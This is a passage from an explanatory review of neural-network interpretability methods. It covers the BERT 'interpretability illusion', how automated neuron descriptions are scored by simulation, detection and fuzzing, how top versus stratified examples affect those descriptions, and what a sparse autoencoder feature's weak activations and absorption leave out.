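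which is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with nothing in common. L averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), although it was significant at the usual 5% level in only two of the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. The test does support a link, but "primarily" seems too strong when the overlap is so close to zero even for the directions with patterns. (Narrow histogram bins would also push the number down, so its absolute size is hard to interpret.)

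The researchers also checked whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. A sentence that lies far from all the others is likely to be extreme in many directions. For example, one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most distant 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted even when they left out the most distant 10%.

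Annotators differed a great deal. One reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56. But these differences can't be the main cause, because the same people, working blind, agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets. Some of those patterns were probably real, since every corpus covers some topics more than others.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The map analogy might suggest that directions in BERT never mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that some do, and they distinguish three ways in which the space could represent a concept:

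- A *global concept* has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever the starting point.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept steadily becomes more common.

They looked for directions by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups rise or fall steadily, so a steady trend would appear by chance 1.7% of the time. The test covered 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus.

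Between 23% and 30% of the word-neuron pairs had a steady trend within a single corpus. Between 7% and 11% had one in both of two corpora, and 1.9% had one in all four.

The figures for two corpora include some pairs in which the word becomes more common in one corpus and rarer in the other. If we count only trends in the same direction, the range is 5.9% to 10.7%, with the highest value for the two corpora from Wikipedia. If trends in different corpora were unrelated, the range would be about 3% to 4%. So some trends carry over, but most don't. About a third of the steady trends in the novels reappeared in the same direction in the Wikipedia sample.

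Some of the others may have disappeared only because of noise. A word that occurs 100 times in a corpus has about 20 occurrences in each group, so random variation can easily hide a real trend. The drop from one corpus to two therefore probably overstates how many directions are specific to a corpus. Noise may also help explain why the tokens with the most consistent trends are very common ones. The double quotation mark had a consistent trend for 125 neurons, and the word "can" had one for 120.

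A list of top sentences can hide a global concept as well as suggest a false one. If a direction combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one example of each, and a reader would see no pattern.

### Random directions in newer language models

The BERT study covers one model without fine-tuning and mostly one layer, with only an informal look at layers 2 and 7. It uses one vector per sentence, whereas most later work measures activations at every token.

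The study uses "neuron" to mean a position in a layer's output, and there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with such positions. There is more reason to expect them to line up with the neurons inside a layer's feed-forward network, because a nonlinear function acts on each of those separately. A random direction might therefore do much better in a comparison with a BERT output position than with a feed-forward neuron.

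In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also found that positions in the internal state of small Pythia models were no more interpretable than random directions. They measured interpretability by having GPT-4 describe each direction from five texts that activated it strongly, then having GPT-3.5 use the description to predict activations on other texts. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher than both, but their advantage almost vanished in the final layer, the one examined in the BERT study.

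An earlier report from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found the opposite in one layer of the smallest Pythia model, where single positions clearly outscored random directions. Its main score used both strongly activating passages and random ones. Some positions stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers, so a description like "numeric values" can separate the two groups without predicting which tokens within a passage activate the position most. The report therefore treats the high scores as misleading, but they suggest that single positions sometimes carry information about a whole passage, which is closer to what the BERT study measured.

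Random directions are also a useful test for SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates each feature's activation, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction in the weighted sum. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. A language model then used descriptions of the features to judge which texts activated them. It was right 88% of the time for these SAEs, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs and 50% for guessing.

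The directions here were not fully random, which limits the similarity to the BERT result. They could turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines what activates a feature, could learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a version closer to the BERT experiment, with the encoder frozen at random values. In that version, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%, and random directions did much worse than learned ones.

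One reason may be that random directions respond to too much. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, explains that about half of all random directions activate positively on any given token, because a random direction is as likely to point towards the model's internal state as away from it. When the study tested units on passages written to match the name of a different unit, accuracy was still 36% to 66% for neurons and random directions, but only 2% to 4% for SAE features.

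### What several corpora can and cannot fix

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Testing neuron 221 on a second corpus would have been enough to show that "song titles" doesn't fully describe it.

Later studies have often used a mixed collection of text instead. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this may protect its results on GPT-2 from the illusion. It studied feed-forward neurons that help the model predict one particular next word, using texts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. For all 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head that it checked, the top texts came from at least two of those datasets, and for 46 pairs, from at least three.

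That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that each dataset alone would have led to the same description. The choice of neurons is a better argument, because the word a neuron helps to predict gives it a meaning that doesn't depend on its top examples. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

*NeuronScope* (2026) combines strongly activating texts from chatbot conversations and web pages, and allows each neuron to have several meanings. The 38% figure from BERT suggests that researchers need to be careful about how they combine corpora. If they merge the corpora before ranking the texts, the corpus with higher activations can fill the whole list. Taking the top examples from each corpus separately avoids this. It is less clear how different the corpora need to be, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van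 der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that explanation scores for individual SAE features were unstable even between two general collections of web text.

Using more corpora also doesn't help find triggers that never appear among the examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) looked for such triggers by inserting candidate tokens into short template sentences and measuring the activation. For one SAE feature, the programming keyword "endforeach" was among the two strongest tokens in all six templates but appeared in none of the feature's published examples. It may well have occurred somewhere in the underlying corpus.

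A description that holds in every corpus still does not show that the model uses the direction. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found readable features in networks that had learned nothing. A sensible control is to put random directions through the same multi-corpus test. If their descriptions hold across corpora as often as those of neurons, agreement between corpora is no better evidence than the original top ten sentences.

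## Automated descriptions written from top, random and stratified examples

The annotators in the BERT study read ten sentences per neuron. Nobody can do that for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers often give the job to language models. In *automated interpretability*, one language model describes a unit from a set of examples, and the same model or another tests the description on different examples. The researcher therefore selects examples twice. If both sets come mainly from the top of the unit's range, a description that fits only the top can score highly.

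### How GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2

The best-known early version of this method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team selected the examples. The team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model. For each neuron, it kept the five excerpts with the highest activations, or one in 12,000. GPT-4 received these five as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a short description of the neuron.

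To test the description, GPT-4 then *simulated* the neuron. It read the description and a new excerpt, this time without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. If aᵢ is the true activation at token i and sᵢ the simulated one, the score is their correlation over all the tokens in the test excerpts:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where ā and s̄ are the averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a simulation unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so GPT-4 only had to get the pattern right, not the size of the activations.

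OpenAI's summary of the project reports that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. According to the summary, a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". This wording is careful because it doesn't cover the neuron's weaker activations.

Bills and colleagues used top examples because, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they found that highly activating excerpts led to better descriptions than random ones. This isn't surprising, since a random excerpt may not activate the neuron at all. The comparison doesn't establish whether top examples are better than a random selection of texts that do activate the neuron.

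The layout of the excerpts seems to matter much less, at least when a capable model writes the descriptions. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler layouts. All four improved GPT-3.5's descriptions, but they made no significant difference overall to GPT-4's.

Their study also contains a small case of the winner's curse. The original layout did slightly better for GPT-4 on neurons with a published score above 0.35, but not on randomly chosen neurons. Lee and colleagues attribute this lead to selection, because the published scores came from GPT-4 using the original layout.

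### Top-and-random and random-only scoring

The scores above come from ten test excerpts per neuron. Five contain some of the neuron's highest activations and five are random, so this is called *top-and-random* scoring. *Random-only* scoring leaves out the top excerpts.

The average top-and-random score is low. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average of 0.16 for 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data. Lee and colleagues got 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons described by GPT-4, although they used the weaker GPT-3.5 for the simulation. Bills and colleagues found that random-only scores were significantly lower than top-and-random scores for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found the same for SAE features in small Pythia models.

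The gap arises partly because the descriptions fit strong activations better than ordinary ones, and partly because the sample is small. Ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens, and strong activations are rare, so a random set will probably contain none. The correlation then depends on small fluctuations that even a good description wouldn't predict. Cunningham and colleagues argue that random excerpts are the right test if there are enough of them, and that top-and-random scoring is a reasonable substitute otherwise.

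The two-concept feature from the introduction shows how scoring a description on top and random texts together can overrate it. Suppose each text has a single activation value, and the random texts are drawn from those on which the feature fires. The five top texts are all about A, with an average activation of about 10.5. There is a 77% chance that the five random texts are all about B, with an average activation of about 4. In that case, someone who has only the description "texts about A" would predict a high activation for the top five and zero for the random five. The correlation between predicted and actual activations would be about 0.98, even though the description misses 95% of the texts on which the feature fires. On the five random texts alone, the correlation would be undefined because every prediction would be zero.

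Chen shows how much a top-and-random score can depend on the difference between top and random excerpts alone. A rule that ignores the description and predicts 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227 on average, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulation. The rule beats the simulation on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 wasn't told which excerpts were which, so it didn't use this shortcut.

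The descriptions still carry some information. When Chen repeated the simulation with a newer commercial model called Jev, the average was 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with descriptions of other neurons.

### Testing descriptions for precision and recall

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these descriptions, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, using a method that doesn't depend on top excerpts. They found the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 given in the introduction.

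To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit a description, put each one into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired on it. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

GPT-4 had described one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron fired in a sentence about Wednesday evenings, but also in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, and it didn't fire on "Thursday".

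A description can easily get a high simulation score despite an error like the one on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 50% if the test covers both years equally. But the top excerpts all contain "2000", so only the five random excerpts could reveal the mistake. If a share q of the corpus's excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or roughly 5q when q is small. If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of 1,000, that chance is about 0.5%, and the description can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time.

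Among the 300 descriptions, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall. But all 300 had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and the score may still separate good descriptions from bad ones even if it can't rank the good ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after Y is", replaced a neuron's activation with its value for a different input, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that it did.

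OpenAI had already found a partial remedy for low precision. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them, which raised scores.

### Detection and fuzzing scores

Simulation takes a lot of compute, which is one reason researchers tested each description on so few excerpts. Paulo and colleagues developed tests that take less compute and involve predicting only whether a unit fires, not how strongly. They argue this captures most of what matters for SAE features, which are inactive nearly all the time.

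In *detection*, a language model reads the description and several short texts, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model checks whether all the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are on the tokens where the feature fires or, if it doesn't fire in that text, on other tokens. If half the texts activate the feature, guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests.

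With Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, both tests cost less than a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation. This makes it practical to test a description on 200 texts from the feature's whole range.

Detection and fuzzing scores can differ sharply. One feature fired mostly on the word "is", in phrases such as "this is needed because", and its description was about verbs that link a subject to further information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scoring model recognized the marked verbs. It scored only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs appear everywhere and the description doesn't specify which kinds of text activate the feature.

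Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fit particular texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But asking whether a description fits activating texts doesn't test its precision, as the pet example in the introduction showed, so agreement with these ratings gives a score only limited support.

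### The comparison of sampling methods

Paulo and colleagues used these tests, which need less compute, to compare ways of choosing the examples from which a model writes a feature's description. They used more than 500 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each description from 40 texts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed.

The 40 texts came from one of three sources: the feature's highest activations, a random sample of all the texts that activated it, or a *stratified* sample. For a stratified sample, the researcher sorts the activating texts by strength, divides them into bands of equal size, and draws the same number from each band.

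The test set for each feature had 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not activate it. The table gives the median scores, including an *embedding* score. To compute this score, a small model turns the description and each text into vectors. The score is the probability that a random activating text is closer to the description than a random non-activating one.

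| Source of the 40 examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified sample | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Top examples gave the worst descriptions by the first two measures, though the differences were small. For comparison, going from 10 examples to 40 raised the fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. Covering the whole range therefore helps about as much as quadrupling the number of examples, and it takes almost no extra work.

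On the embedding score, however, descriptions written from top examples did better. Paulo and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because a short, specific description works better as a search query, even when it misses some of what the feature does.

Random and stratified samples did about equally well, as one would expect with 40 examples. A random sample of that size misses any given tenth of the range only 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). With ten examples, that rises to 35%, so stratified sampling should matter more when the describing model is given only a few texts.

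The medians also obscure the trade-off mentioned in the introduction. Descriptions written from top examples are better at ruling out non-activating texts but worse at recognizing activating ones. When the test set weights both kinds of text equally, the gain on the first partly offsets the loss on the second. All descriptions were less accurate on weaker activations, but accuracy fell most for those written from top examples.

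A better writer might not have helped. People wrote descriptions for 100 features, and their median scores were 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, almost the same as Llama's. They did clearly better only on simulation, with 0.36 against Llama's 0.29.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the weakness of top examples with a feature that fires on words related to buffers. From the top examples, the explainer model described the concept of a buffer as "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". From examples across the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned the words "buff" and "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The feature seems to respond partly to the letters, not only to the concept. The narrow description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broader one scored 0.95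 and 0.93.

A wider sample can also make the pattern harder to see. Another feature fired on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The model identified this pattern from the top examples, and its description scored 0.89 on both tests. From a random sample of activating texts, it produced a vague statement about words near prepositions, articles and expressions of possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues warn that stratified samples can cause the same problem.

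These two features are illustrations, so they don't show how often each failure occurs. The medians suggest that overly narrow descriptions lower scores somewhat more overall, but a vague description can lower the score for a single feature much more. Since scoring takes little compute, a researcher could write one description from top examples and another from a stratified sample, then keep whichever scores higher. A fair estimate of that description's score would need fresh texts, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate (the winner's curse).

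A test on top examples alone would have missed the buffer feature's problem, since the narrow description fits those examples. The two-concept feature illustrates how much the choice of examples can change the score. The description "texts about A" is always right on that feature's top texts. But nearly all the texts about A are in the top tenth of the activation range, where they make up about half of the texts. A test with ten texts from each tenth would therefore contain only about five texts about A among its 100 activating texts. Even if the description correctly ruled out all 100 silent texts, its accuracy would be 52.5%.

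Sampling the activating texts more evenly doesn't solve the problem of precision, because precision depends on the texts that don't activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, says in a blog post that randomly drawn counterexamples are only weak evidence of precision. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", and its description is "the word stop". Random texts that don't activate the feature will rarely contain "stop", so the description will look precise. A harder test would use texts that activate similar features. Paulo and colleagues suggest this too, and point to earlier findings that many descriptions can't distinguish between closely related features.

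For some features, no selection of input texts leads to a good description. Paulo and colleagues found a feature, with a detection score of 0.6, that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it. They describe such features by strengthening them and observing how the model's output changes. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe this way than features with high ones.

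### Several descriptions for one unit

If a unit responds to two unrelated things, one short description has to leave something out or become vague. *NeuronScope* avoids this by splitting a neuron's activation patterns into separate components and describing each one. It then compares the descriptions with the neuron's actual activations and revises them. In three open language models, the resulting descriptions correlated more strongly with the actual activations than descriptions written in a single pass.

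Correlation is a suitable measure for this comparison because, unlike recall, it accounts for texts on which the description wrongly predicts an activation. Recall alone would always favour the longest list, since adding another meaning can never reduce recall. But some of the improvement may come from the revisions and not from having several descriptions, because OpenAI had found that revision alone raised scores.

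Writing several descriptions doesn't help if the examples contain only one of the meanings. In the two-concept example, the top 100 texts are all about A, so a method given only those texts would find a single component, however well it could separate meanings. The image-labelling method of La Rosa and colleagues avoids this problem by covering every band of activation, but it gives each band only one label.

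### What current tools use

Many researchers still write descriptions from top examples. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues described the ten highest-activating sequences as the standard choice and used them in their own experiments. They cited earlier evidence of these sequences' influence and the need to limit computation. Some rare features had fewer than ten activating texts, so the model saw their full range.

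Paulo and colleagues' main pipeline instead shows texts from different bands of activation to the model that writes the descriptions. They took the idea from earlier work at Anthropic and released their software as a library called delphi. Stratified sampling has therefore been available for years, but it hasn't replaced the use of the top ten examples.

The more common tools for testing descriptions have moved from simulation towards yes-or-no questions. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that a language model writes a description of a feature from some examples, then predicts which texts in a separate set activate that feature. The paper calls the score "average precision", but its formula gives the share of correct predictions, which is accuracy.

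Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of model features, stores the results of fuzzing tests. Chen examined 1,001 of these tests for features of GPT-2 small. Each test had 20 examples that activated the feature and five that did not. The activating examples were cut to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which fell on the middle token 91% of the time. A description is therefore tested mostly on the text right around the strongest activation, even if the feature also activates elsewhere.

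Chen also found that the number of marks reveals whether a text is activating or silent. In activating texts, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In silent texts, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an average activating text, which is a larger number. Silent texts therefore had 3.6 marks on average, and activating texts had 1.9. A rule based on the number of marks on silent texts, without the description, was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that read the descriptions.

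There is little sign that the scoring models had learned to count marks, which would have been a serious problem. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, while that of the counting rule fell to chance. The other scoring model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different clue, since it was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating text if the middle token had no mark. Such texts may also be harder to judge, but Llama did only slightly worse on them.

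## What the strongest examples of a sparse autoencoder feature leave out

Researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope that each feature will respond to a single concept. If a feature did so perfectly, its strongest examples would show what all its activations are about, and it would fire wherever the concept appeared. But many weak activations don't fit the name that the strong ones suggest, and some features don't fire on texts that look just like their known examples. Reading a wider range of activating texts can reveal only the first problem.

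### Sampling every level of activation

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a one-layer language model. They had noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only their top examples. So they divided each feature's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled equally from each.

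Unlike the tenths that Paulo and colleagues used for their stratified samples, these intervals don't contain equal numbers of texts. The lowest few usually contain most of the texts, so sampling the intervals equally heavily over-represents strong activations. With the two-concept feature from the introduction, roughly 38% of the sample would be about A, although A accounts for only 5% of firings. The method helps show what a feature responds to at each strength, but not how often it does so.

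One of the researchers then rated how well 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons fitted an overall interpretation of each unit, without knowing which units were features and which were neurons. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the features' intervals and 0 for the neurons'. Intervals with stronger activations fitted better than those with weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, and that the mismatch would show mainly at low activations.

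For a few features, a program could check how well the explanation fits the activations. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which a program can easily recognize from the characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share is 98% when the activation is above 5, but only 25% when the feature is barely active. Most tokens that barely activate the feature are therefore not Arabic, but a very weak activation is still evidence of Arabic, because 25% is about 190 times the rate in the training text.

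A poor fit at low activations can also result from a flawed test. Another feature responds to DNA sequences, and the program checked for these by looking for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The program and the feature often disagreed at low activations. When the researchers looked at examples of these disagreements, the feature was right in all but two. For instance, the program had rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space.

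### Grading examples by strength

About eight months later, Templeton and colleagues chose four features of Claude 3 Sonnet with straightforward meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure. For each feature, they had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activating texts from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the concept clearly matches the text).

The strongest examples all fitted well, and the fit got worse as activation fell. The bridge feature fired weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Some weak examples of the transit feature were mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through, which are far removed from trains and ferries but arguably related to tunnels.

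Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The activation might reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present, or how typical an example is. The SAE might have separated the concepts badly, or features whose directions overlap might interfere with each other. The researchers' description of the feature might also be slightly wrong.

If activation tracks confidence or typicality, the description based on the strong examples is right, and the weak examples are uncertain or marginal cases of the same thing. If that description is wrong, the weak examples are evidence of what the right one would be. The four features were picked for their clarity, so they can't show which explanation is most common.

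Later work at Anthropic didn't always examine the whole range of activations either. In a blind comparison of SAEs described in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, raters saw the top examples and the seven highest activation intervals. The team left out the lower intervals partly because patterns of weak activation differ noticeably between types of SAE and would have revealed the type to the raters.

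### Finding the odd text out

The ratings above depend on a written description, so a bad description can make a good feature look inconsistent. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this by showing a judge five short texts and asking which one doesn't belong. Four of the texts activate the same feature and come from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth activates other features but not this one. The judge sees the active tokens highlighted in the four texts and randomly chosen tokens highlighted in the fifth.

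People picked the odd text out of five in 64% of trials, and in 78% when the other four came from the highest tenths of the feature's activation range. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, they saw it in 55% of all trials and in nearly three quarters of those with strong examples. However, the participants were the researchers, and they tested only 105 features, all from a small language model with 135 million parameters.

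Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but stayed clearly above chance throughout the range. For the most interpretable features, it remained above 75% even in the lowest tenths. So weak examples usually have something in common. But this test can't show whether weak and strong examples share the same thing, because the four activating texts always come from the same tenth. A feature that responded to songs when strongly active and to recipes when weakly active could get a perfect score.

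In a second test, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the range. The result should depend on what kind of feature it is:

- If the feature marks one concept as simply present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike, and accuracy should be about 20%.
- If the feature measures the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, accuracy should rise with the distance between the two tenths. A weak text among strong ones should be as easy to find as a strong text among weak ones.
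- If the feature responds strongly to one clear concept and weakly to another, the odd text should be easy to find in both cases.

Paulo and Belrose gave this test to the language model Llama 3.1 70B, using 3,700 features. The model found a text from the lowest tenth among four from the highest tenth in 51% of trials. When it had to find a strong text among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

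None of the three patterns fits this result. The most likely explanation is that strong examples closely resemble one another, so a weak one stands out among them, while weak examples vary too much for a strong one to stand out. The strong text may even be the clearest case of whatever the five texts loosely share, which would make it the one a judge is least likely to pick as the odd one out. A typical feature would then have a core of similar strong examples surrounded by a much more varied set of weak ones.

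Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. This doesn't mean that most are polysemantic, because a single concept would produce the same asymmetry if it had many kinds of marginal case or if its weak activations included a lot of unrelated text. Texts that activated the feature weakly were harder to pick out from strong examples than texts on which it didn't fire, so they seem to share something with the strong examples.

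The asymmetry does count against the idea that features typically have two clear meanings, one at strong activation and one at weak. But these are averages, and some features may still work that way. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that ordinary neurons often do, with different concepts activating the same neuron at distinct levels that overlap little.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found more evidence that activation measures degree. They gave a language model a description of a feature, written from its strong examples, and asked it to order three texts by activation (one low, one medium and one high). Guessing would get the whole order right one time in six, but the model averaged a little over 60% across more than 600 SAEs. A model that always recognized the strongest text but guessed the order of the other two would get 50%, so the descriptions seem to be of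 some use for weaker activations as well.

Yes-or-no tests such as detection and fuzzing miss this information. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features and, for each, wrote a false description that swapped the inputs with high and medium activations. Their ranking test scored the true description higher for all 80 features. The yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22, because each feature fires on the same inputs under both descriptions.

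### Do weak activations matter?

Defenders of top examples can accept all this and still argue that weak activations don't matter much. A feature's contribution to the model's internal state is its activation multiplied by its direction, so an activation of 10 moves the state ten times as far as an activation of 1. Bricken and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model this carries over almost directly to the output, because the feature's effect on the score of each possible next token is linear apart from a rescaling step. They expect the same pattern in larger models, where more layers come between the feature and the output, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for it.

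Templeton and colleagues add that very weak activations probably mean little. They observed that setting small activations to zero made the remaining ones fit better without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. They don't give figures for either effect.

The main objection to naming a feature after its strongest examples is that weak activations are far more common. AIZI (2024) points out in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that text at the bridge feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own ratings. Reading the published graph by eye, AIZI estimates that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. The post compares naming a feature this way to calling water "the drowning liquid".

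Both points can be true at once, since one concerns the effect of a single activation and the other concerns how many there are. What matters is the total. Suppose the label fits 10% of a feature's activations, and these are r times as strong as the rest on average. Their share of the total activation is then

0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9),

which reaches one half when r = 9. If we use squared activation instead, which is closer to what matters for reconstructing the model's state, r only has to be about 3, provided activations within each group don't vary much. Neither side reports r for the bridge feature. It would be easy to calculate from the activations and ratings behind Anthropic's graph, and it would settle a good part of the disagreement.

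The answer also depends on what the feature is used for. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For this kind of control, only the meaning of very strong activations matters. Weaker activations also matter for monitoring, as in AIZI's example of shutting down an AI system whenever a feature for errors in code fires too much. With a low threshold, weak and irrelevant activations would cause false alarms, and with a high one, the monitor would miss real errors.

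Researchers have made few direct measurements of how much weak activations affect a model's output. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero and checked how this changed the model's predictions. At about half its maximum activation, the feature still helped the model predict Arabic characters, though less than at full strength. This result covers medium activations, but not the barely active range, where three quarters of the tokens aren't Arabic. A commenter on AIZI's post reports, without giving figures, that removing small activations also harms a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones.

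The type of SAE also affects how weak a feature's activations can be. The SAEs in both Anthropic studies use ReLU, a function that lets a feature's activation rise smoothly from zero. A *TopK* SAE calculates a score for every feature, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. Its weakest activations are therefore not close to zero. In the public TopK SAEs that *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines, the cutoff was between 6% and 15% of the highest score on the same token.

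A feature near the cutoff can easily switch on or off. Setting one feature in an earlier layer to zero changed the selection of features in a later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When a feature crossed the cutoff, its activation typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score. In a ReLU SAE, features also often crossed zero, but with little effect. So rounding weak activations to zero may be fairly harmless in the kind of SAE Anthropic used, but less so in a TopK SAE. However, these experiments measured changes in other SAE features, not in the text the model writes.

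The argument from size also applies to whole features. If large activations matter most, then so do the features that contribute most to the total activation, and ideally these would be the easiest to understand. Zhang and Wang found that they are slightly harder. In their ranking test, the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE.

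### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

A feature's examples also can't show where it fails to fire. Templeton and colleagues describe this as harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature was the most active feature, on average, in every language. This is encouraging, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is a very easy test.

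The strongest examples in a corpus may not be the strongest possible. *ContextBench* (2025) tests programs that edit a text to raise a feature's activation. One feature's published top examples suggested that it responded mainly to recent celebrities, but edited texts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The label "recent celebrities" was therefore too narrow.

Bricken and colleagues also noticed that a feature can miss text that fits its description. Their Arabic feature didn't fire on five examples of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", although it fired on the surrounding text. A different feature for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Detecting Arabic would require both features, but neither one's top examples would show that.

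### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains one reason for such gaps. It studies how Google's Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word, a good test case because the right answer is always known. In one SAE, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S" and fires on most words that do. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

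To find where the information about the letter had gone, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to recognize words starting with S from the model's internal state. The probe gives a direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085 points only slightly in this direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 typically does, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

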